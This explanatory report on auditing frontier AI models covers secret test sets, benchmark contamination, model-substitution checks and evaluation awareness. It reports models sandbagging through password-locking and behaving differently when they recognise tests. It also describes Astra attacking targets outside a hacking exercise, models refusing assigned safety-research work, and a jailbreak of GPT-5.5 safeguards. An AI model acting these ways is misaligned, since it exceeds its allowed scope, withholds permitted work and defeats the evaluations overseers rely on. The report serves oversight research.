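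The proposed team could audit the model, the systems around it, or the company's decisions. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about its dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest and need scarce experts. Audits of systems cover things such as access rights, monitoring and incident response, and can use methods from computer security. Audits of decisions examine who approved a release and what they knew at the time. These audits are the cheapest, but also the easiest to pass while something is badly wrong. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and procedures but left known weaknesses unrepaired before its 2017 data breach.

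Anthropic's August report contains an example of what an audit of systems might catch. According to one security commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively raised its rating of one category of chemical and biological risk. A routine check that each safeguard is running and covers what it should might have found the gap within weeks. Reviewing the company's argument, which assumed that the safeguard worked, would not have found it.

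Timing is a harder problem. Companies in other industries typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, or about three between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for governance and the more stable systems, and more frequent audits for the areas that change fastest. When something unexpected happens, the team could also do a limited review lasting six to eight weeks.

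One objection to relying on internal work is that company staff are never independent. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see internal audit as "marking one's own homework". The IAASB states that neither internal auditors nor the function they work for is independent in the way an outside auditor must be. A direct line to the board helps only if the board is willing to overrule managers. Internal auditors also depend on the company for their salaries, and may hold shares that lose value on bad news.

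However, internal teams can see things that outsiders cannot. They are present when engineers change the training process, they can look up any record without negotiating access, and they will still be there in six months to check whether anyone fixed a problem. They also pose less risk to trade secrets. METR's experience partly supports this argument. Anthropic's staff had the records on training pressure and knew about the faults in the SHADE-Arena experiments, and METR learned of both only because Anthropic told it.

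The same two cases show the limit of the reply. Staff could have found the training pressure before METR asked about it, but they did not, and the first draft would have given readers the wrong answer. Insiders' knowledge helps the public only if somebody asks the right question and the company discloses the answer. An internal audit team would make both more likely, but if it reported only to the board, nobody outside the company would know what it had found.

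Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit plans the work and brings in outside specialists for the most important parts. The company could then keep its most sensitive material within the internal team and give the outsiders checked answers to structured questions. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review as a model, because METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to its list of assumptions. But the outsiders' conclusions would be only as reliable as the answers they received, and Anthropic had to correct one of its answers to METR.

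An outside auditor can reduce this dependence by asking for the internal team's working papers as well as its answers. AS 2605 lists this as an ordinary way for the two sides to coordinate. For both sabotage reviews, Anthropic gave METR a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal team whose job is to criticise the company's safety case. METR could then see what the team had objected to and check whether the published report dealt with it. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the risk report in October 2026, so they could not make that comparison.

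## Building and protecting a secret test set

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark, and their models may have trained on them. An auditor can avoid this problem by writing a new test and keeping it secret until the model has been tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them against gaming, and a secret test lets auditors do both. But a secret test takes a lot of work to build and is easy to expose, because running it once on a closed model usually sends every question to the developer.

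### How leaked items change a score

Contamination often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, which includes benchmark questions and their answers. A developer could also train on a test deliberately, and an outsider who sees only the score could not tell which had happened.

Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of some kind, but a fifth of the test items have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. Its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. An auditor who knew the leaked share could recover the model's true rate, (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 50%. Auditors seldom know that share, so they write a new test of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. Both tests have to be large. With 100 items in each, a gap of 10 points could easily be chance, but with 500 in each it is about three times the standard error.

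Contamination makes a model look more capable, which on a test of dangerous abilities is an error on the side of caution. But a developer that has the test items can also lower the score by training the model to refuse or fail those questions. The password-locked models in the sandbagging experiment show that such training works. Keeping the items secret protects the auditor from both inflated and lowered scores.

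The best-known twin of a public test set is GSM1k, which imitates the school arithmetic problems in GSM8k and is now mainly of historical interest. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems and checked that they matched the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder. Some models still scored up to 8% lower on it, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size.

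The strongest models showed hardly any gap. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. If so, contamination matters most when a test is near the limit of a model's ability, as tests of whether a model has just crossed a danger threshold usually are.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

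SWE-bench gives a model a software project and a description of a real bug, then runs tests to see whether the model's fix works. The bugs come from 12 popular open-source projects. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that engineers had screened, and scores on it became a standard part of model releases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting those scores in February.

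OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per problem to try to get three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recite what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct fixes.

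The two faults make each other worse. One test required a parameter that the problem description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model would be unlikely to score much above 84% without memorization. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so further gains would largely have measured memorization.

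*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much memory contributes to models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers disguised the software projects without changing what the code does, by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. The disguise might have made the problems harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to bugs from after the models' release. Scores on those did not fall, although the models needed more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity with the projects had raised the original scores.

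*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removed the problems it judged contaminated. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified then lost up to 11.8% of their scores, enough to lower a score of 80% to about 71%. All ten lost more than 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours, but less than 10% on quicker bugs. This fits the GSM1k results, where memory helped most on problems a model could not otherwise solve.

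Contamination distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts their absolute scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that it raised the scores of widely used public models fairly evenly and left their ranking mostly intact. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private parts, 47 model configurations scored almost the same on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. These results are more reassuring for a buyer choosing between two models than for an auditor deciding whether a model scores above 50%, because contamination can lift a model from 45% to 55% even if it lifts every other model by the same amount.

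### Making the set

The safest items come from material newer than the model's training data. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, has a private version with 140 questions a month, written from newly published case reports. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects fresh software bugs automatically. Other test builders hire experts to write original problems, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) did for 100 coding tasks. It keeps 76 of the tasks private and has checked those 76 for similarity against 93 public datasets.

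Rewording old public questions takes less effort than writing new ones but is less reliable. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2025 test of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that kept the meaning of the questions reliably made them more resistant to contamination. Even original questions can have public answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before on FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, but it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the problem's author had not known about the preprint. A literature search before the test would be a sensible extra step.

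The question writers should have no contract with the developer and no stake in it. They should also avoid drafting questions in a commercial chatbot, which would send them to an AI company before the test exists. Zhang and colleagues did not let their writers use language models at all.

Before the first run, the auditor writes down the marking rule, the number of attempts, the time and spending limits, and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. Auditors can fool themselves as easily as developers can, so a rule chosen after seeing the answers is suspect even if an auditor chose it. SWE-rebench, for example, runs every model five times with the same prompts and harness.

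The auditor can also publish a hash of the set in advance. A hash is the short code that tamper-evident logs use. When the auditor later releases the items, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. The auditor adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise a developer could use the hash to check a guess at the wording of a short question. An auditor could still publish ten hashes and later reveal only the set with the most striking result, so readers should count the hashes and ask about any set that never appears. The hash does not show that the items are good or that nobody has leaked them.

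Someone other than the writers then has to check the items. For GSM1k, a second group of people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. This removed about a third of the problems, leaving 1,419 of 2,108, even though they covered only school arithmetic. An auditor who commissions 300 expert-level questions should expect to use far fewer.

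The auditor regularly replaces test items because no set stays secret forever. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95% on it. They also held back a few finished problems that they never sent to any company. If a later model does much better on the exposed items than on problems held back this way, the exposed items have probably leaked.

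### Running the test without showing it to the developer

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so an ordinary test sends the questions to the company being audited. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, typed its secret problems into a company's public website to test GPT-5.2 Pro after the API kept timing out, as its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier test in which the models also had web search, which could pass parts of a question on to a search engine. The developer does not receive the answer key, but it could pay experts to solve the questions.

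The simplest remedy is a contract in which the developer agrees not to store the questions or train on them. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k through companies' APIs because they believed companies do not normally train on such data. Outsiders cannot check whether the developer keeps this promise, so it is no better as evidence than a statement from the developer's staff. Such a contract is also hardest to get for the tests that matter most, since developers have good reasons to keep records of requests about weapons or hacking.

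A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, gives stronger protection because even the machine's owner should not be able to read that memory. The auditor and the developer agree on a program that will run the test and release only certain results. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash. Each side checks that the hash matches the program they agreed on. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, the auditor sends the encrypted questions, and only the enclave can decrypt them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also proposes putting the signed result in a public registry.

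OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied a set of biology questions and Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran the test on a graphics processor with enclave features.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot test of its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, tested the model with unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the responses.

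The pilot shows that the method works on a real product, but Flash-Lite is a small model, far less capable than Google's best. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud. Enclaves are meant to keep out the company that owns the machine, but in 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from several types by attaching equipment to a server's memory. A developer with physical access to the servers could do the same, so an auditor should prefer a cloud company with no stake in the result.

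Much of the difficulty is organisational. Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools like these probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Releasing only a score also weakens the evidence, because nobody can read the transcripts and notice that the harness was broken. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing that the transcripts go only to the auditor.

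Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run the test, and prove that the model with that hash scored 43%. Readers would see neither the model nor the test. But whoever produces the proof needs both, so a developer that produces it sees the questions. To hide them, the two sides would have to combine the proof with an enclave or with methods for computing jointly on data that neither reveals. Producing a proof also takes far more computing than running the model, which for now rules out routine use on the largest models.

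### How repeated scoring leaks information

A developer can learn from a hidden test without seeing any of the questions if it gets enough scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the developer submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores 50%, give or take about 1.6 points. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, keeps the others, and then answers each question by majority vote. The combined sheet scores about 60%. With 400 random sheets, it would score about 69%. On new questions for which the developer has no scores, it would still get about 50%.

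A team that keeps every change that raises its score on a hidden test set, and drops the others, can gradually fit its system to that set. This is called adaptive overfitting. A recent contest in measuring muscles from ultrasound images is an example. Entrants could see their scores on 103 images while they worked, and the final ranking used 206 others. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports that every listed entry did worse on the final images, with the main entry's error rising from 0.239 to 0.276. One entry had almost the same error on both sets, which suggests that the final images were not much harder, though a single entry is weak evidence.

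In 2015, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a rule for leaderboards called the Ladder. The scorer announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With the same 100 random sheets, a previous best of 50% and a margin of 3 points, only about three sheets would reach 53%. After the first of them, the next would need 56%, which almost no random sheet achieves. The developer would end up with one sheet at about 53% and almost no information about how to combine the rest. However, a real improvement of 2 points would also go unannounced.

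Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method in the same year, the reusable holdout. The entrant scores a model on its own practice data, and the scorer compares the result with the model's score on the hidden set. If the practice score is 71% and the hidden score is 70%, the scorer repeats 71%, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If the practice score is 85% and the hidden score is 70%, the scorer gives the hidden score with random noise added. So the entrant learns about the hidden set mainly when its model has overfitted to the practice data.

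An auditor usually needs neither method and can instead score each model once, just before its release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calculates that a typical developer improves its best score on a benchmark every 2.5 to 3.3 months, so scoring each improvement would produce about four scores a year. Four random sheets in the example above would give a combined score of only about 52%.

### ARC-AGI's semi-private and private sets

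ARC-AGI, a family of visual puzzle tests for AI, uses separate hidden sets to deal with both kinds of leak. The 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each.

| Set | Who receives the puzzles | Main use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice | Models train on the puzzles |
| Semi-private | The organisers, and companies whose models they test through an API | Scores for commercial models, and live scores during the yearly contest | A company keeps the puzzles, or entrants learn from repeated scores |
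| Private | Only the organisers, who run entrants' programs without internet access | The final ranking in the contest | The final scores reveal a little |

The private set is more secure because the organisers run each entrant's program on their own machines instead of sending the puzzles out. The most capable closed models cannot be tested this way because their developers do not hand them over. Their scores come from the semi-private set, and readers have to trust the companies that received it.

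Repeated scoring can compromise a test set even when its puzzles are kept offline. ARC-AGI-1's private set had only 100 puzzles, which the organisers reused in every contest from 2020 to 2024. By their count, entrants received about 10,000 scores from it in that time, and the organisers warned that this put the set at risk of overfitting. For the 2025 contest, they gave live scores on the semi-private set and saved the private one for the end.

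### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer having access to a supposedly secret test. Epoch AI announced the benchmark, which OpenAI had paid for, in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

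Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record FrontierMath score from OpenAI's own runs. Epoch later measured a lower score for o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was involved. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them this, and Epoch admits that it should have done so more systematically.

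OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Epoch disclosed this in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and noted that OpenAI employees had publicly described the set as "strongly held out". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician said that Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested the model on a holdout set. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but an oral promise from the company under test is very weak evidence for an auditor, and a written clause would have been easy to add.

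A developer that keeps such a promise still benefits from having access to the test set. A comment in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that running a private benchmark whenever it likes would help a company improve its models by showing which changes raise the score. OpenAI has the solutions to most of the problems, so it can score its models without the limits on repeated scoring.

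By the time of GPT-5.4, Epoch was reporting exactly what OpenAI could see and scoring the model separately on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Tiers 1 to 3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a smaller group of research-level problems that OpenAI commissioned later.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the private test | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
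| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, on held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

Epoch found neither gap statistically significant, but the samples are too small to settle much. On Tiers 1 to 3, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to +25 points, which is consistent with no inflation or a large amount. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not received. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, scoring 50% on those problems and 18% on the ones OpenAI had. Epoch reasonably saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, but the held-out problems may be easier, which would hide some inflation.

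Epoch could use other companies' models as a control for this. OpenAI's access is exclusive, so a model from Anthropic or Google should not benefit from it. If those models score 20 points higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems than on the rest, and an OpenAI model scores only 5 points higher, OpenAI's access probably raised its score on the rest. The comparison uses only results that Epoch already collects.

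The statements of all 20 held-out Tier 4 problems have also passed through OpenAI's servers, because Epoch included them when it ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website. The solutions have not, which used to be strong protection for research-level mathematics. That protection weakens as models improve, because a company can use its newest model to solve the problems and then test or train other models on the answers.

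### Checking a test that nobody can see

Keeping test questions secret also hides their errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch released a second version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the models scored higher on the new version, while their ranking stayed similar. The published scores had understated what the models could do for a year and a half. In a test of dangerous abilities, understated scores could let a dangerous model pass as safe.

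Publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will find its errors quickly. Engineers screened SWE-bench Verified before its release, but OpenAI still took 18 months to report that at least 16% of it was flawed. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. The best models had scored 80.3% on the public tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass.

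Still, OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro only because it was partly public. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divided its 1,865 problems into 731 public ones, 276 from private companies' code, and 858 held back to test for overfitting later. Mixed designs like this let outsiders inspect some of the problems and judge the quality of the rest, provided the parts are similar. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public problems and 15.7% on those from private companies' code, but the two parts came from different kinds of software, so the gap could reflect contamination, a difference in difficulty, or both.

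An auditor with a fully secret test set can hire a second group of experts under a confidentiality agreement and pay them for each error they find. After the final score, the developer can also contest particular failures. The auditor shows it those questions and then retires them, so the developer gets a fair hearing and the set loses only a few questions. Developers have a strong incentive to find correct answers that were marked wrong. On a test of dangerous abilities they have the opposite incentive, so the auditor has to look for these mistakes without their help.

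AI models are now useful for checking test items too. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, AI agents with a human reviewer identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. But an auditor who sends secret items to a commercial model exposes them to the company that runs it, which may be the one under audit. Running an open-weight model on the auditor's own machines avoids this.

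Finally, the auditor can publish a random sample of the items so readers can estimate the quality of the rest. If outside experts check 30 random items and find no errors, up to about 10% of the set could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Epoch has made 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public. Even if these were a random sample and all were sound, up to 22% of the others could contain errors.

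## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

A secret test is good evidence about a product only if the system tested behaved as the product does for customers. The developer may have given the auditor a different model from the one customers use, settings around the model may have blocked some of its answers, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently.

### Whether it is the same model

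A developer can supply the wrong model without meaning to mislead anyone. Much outside testing happens before release, so testers often get a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Apollo Research, for example, tested what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. A company may also compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. Customers could then be using a version that no outsider has tested.

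The clearest evidence of dishonest substitution concerns companies that resell access to other firms' models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study in which about 45.8% of unofficial endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family but gave correct technical details less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make them claim another name. An auditor also cannot expect identical answers from the same model, because its answers vary with hardware and software. Even with randomness switched off, commercial endpoints never exactly matched the researchers'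 own copies of the same models on 100 prompts.

Auditors can compare many answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes the method used in this example, whose results are invented. An auditor has tested a closed model through a private endpoint and wants to know whether the public endpoint serves the same one. The auditor sends 25 prompts to both endpoints, ten times each, and cuts every answer to 50 tokens. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where the tokens match. Suppose two private answers match at 12 positions on average, two public answers at 16, and a private and a public answer at 11. The difference score is 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6. If both endpoints served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to zero.

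To see what scores chance could produce, the auditor pools the 20 answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the score. Only four of 1,000 such splits produce a score of 6 or more. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the auditor asks the developer what differs.

In simulations, this method had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked versions of a model, but it detected the lightest compression much less often. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

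Substitution is harder to detect when the provider replaces only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that the same method did no better than chance when a compressed version supplied only 20% of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer method that scores how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model. An honest provider's settings shift all the scores together, while a substitute adds a few extreme ones, so the method corrects for the common shift and counts the extreme scores. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's IRIS method prompts the model for random numbers and strings, which different models produce with different biases.

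| Method | What the auditor needs | Size of the test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | 250 answers from each source | Median 77.4% detection when every answer comes from the altered version |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | 200 requests, for under $0.16 | At least 69% detection of 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms at or below 6.9% |
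| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | A trusted endpoint and samples from likely substitutes | Set by a small pilot beforehand | 85% average detection of 30% substitution, with 1.7% false alarms, for pairs of models that differ enough |

Close relatives of the claimed model are the hardest substitutes to detect, and also the ones an auditor is most likely to get by mistake. In one setting, the newer method never detected the previous release of the same model at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. Missing such a substitution matters less for claims about ability than for claims about safety. In Cai and colleagues' tests, compressed models mostly scored about as well as the originals on four benchmarks, but a small change to a model might still affect how it handles a harmful request.

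All of these methods need a trusted reference. *KBF* (2026), a check based on which numbers a model can recall, uses one fixed commercial provider as its reference for each model. If that provider served the wrong model, the check could pass other endpoints that made the same substitution. An outsider does not have the weights of a closed model, so the best available reference is the endpoint the auditor tested. The auditor should query the public endpoint through an ordinary customer account and use unpublished prompts, because a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model.

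A difference between endpoints is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and attributed the differences to compression and software. A helpful-only version also differs from the released model by design, so these methods cannot show that the two come from the same original. The auditor has to inspect the training records to establish that.

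Hardware attestation, in which a secure enclave produces a signed statement of what it has loaded, could show whether the model tested is the model in use. If the test server and the public servers attested the same hash of the weights, the auditor would know that they ran the same model, and would have to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer. The hash would also have to cover the filters and the system prompt, since the developer can change those without changing the weights.

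Chips that support attestation exist, and the slowdown is modest. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% on an Nvidia H100 running a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests. In 2025 they named adoption by providers as the main barrier. Google's pilot in August 2026 showed that a closed model can run in an enclave during a test. However, to link such a test to the product, the servers that answer customers would also have to attest to the model they run.

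### Settings that hide ability

Even the right model can look weak if it refuses to answer, a filter blocks its answers, or the auditor exceeds a rate limit and gets errors. A badly designed harness records all three as wrong answers, so the auditor should count them separately.

Outside testers ran into this problem in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found this happening on about 8% of its tasks and included the older model's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI, another tester, published one score that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both scores describe what a customer would get, but neither measures how well Fable itself can answer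 questions on those two subjects.

Auditors ask for a version with the safeguards off when they want to measure a model's ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights released in two forms. Fable is for everyone and blocks some dangerous requests, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic uses Mythos to measure ability and Fable to measure what ordinary users experience, and states which one each test used. It also has a helpful-only version, and it gives outside evaluators versions with safety training, without it, or both. A reader comparing an outside result with Anthropic's should check that both used the same version.

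The auditor must also test the product as customers use it, because a test without safeguards cannot show whether the safeguards work. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that got around OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not verify the final configuration. The institute's finding was good evidence about the earlier setup, but the public had only OpenAI's account of the released one.

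The software around a model can also change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compared three frontier models under four sets of instructions, in 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score on that measure but had no measurable effect on another. An auditor therefore cannot test a model without its safety prompt and then estimate the prompt's effect from results on other models.

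| Version tested | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | What someone could do if the safeguards failed | Whether the safeguards work |
| Released model with filters off | What the model itself refuses | What the filters catch |
| Released product with everything on | What a customer can get today | The ability behind the refusals |

### When the model recognises the test

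In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during the tests. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The UK's AI Security Institute studied this in OpenAI's GPT-5 and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers made each model a research assistant in a simulated AI company and gave it opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another AI model played the users and produced the output of the computer tools. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of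 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the work. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a possible test, but the institute could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

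Souly and colleagues also asked the three Claude models directly to tell tests from real use. The real examples came from the institute's own staff, who use Claude Code at work. When the researchers ran the same kinds of everyday tasks through their simulation, most of the models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to spot despite the convincing surroundings, often because the models noticed the unusually high stakes. The researchers point out that this would not be a problem if models met the same tasks in real use, because they would be just as suspicious there.

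Findings on newer models are less reassuring. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had three days in total, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In its card, OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about its grading to contaminated tests. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for a set of scenarios about blackmail and attempted murder because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them, according to a passage of its system card quoted by Willison (2025).

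A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may break rules because it thinks nothing is real. When the AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises without specifying whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions put the internet off limits, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

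Transcripts also miss some signs that a model suspects it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found such signs only in the model's internal activations in 6.5% of turns, only in its text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. An auditor with the text alone would have noticed them in 1.1% of turns instead of 7.6%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

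Test awareness weakens the developer's tests as much as the auditor's, but the developer can correct for it better because it has the model's activations and records of real use. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When GPT-5.6 Sol was shown a real and a simulated version of the same task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. The rate would be 50% if the simulation were perfect.

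OpenAI also checked whether awareness of the simulation explained its main result, that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. After it removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%. This makes it less likely that Astra only seemed better because it recognised the simulation, although the check cannot exclude tasks in which a model was aware but did not write it down.

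An auditor can gain these advantages by asking for the model's activations, or by choosing which real tasks the developer replays and reading the results. An auditor who can do neither can still collect real examples, as the institute did from its own staff, and report alongside each score how often the model mentioned a test.

### How long a conclusion lasts

A developer can change a model the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

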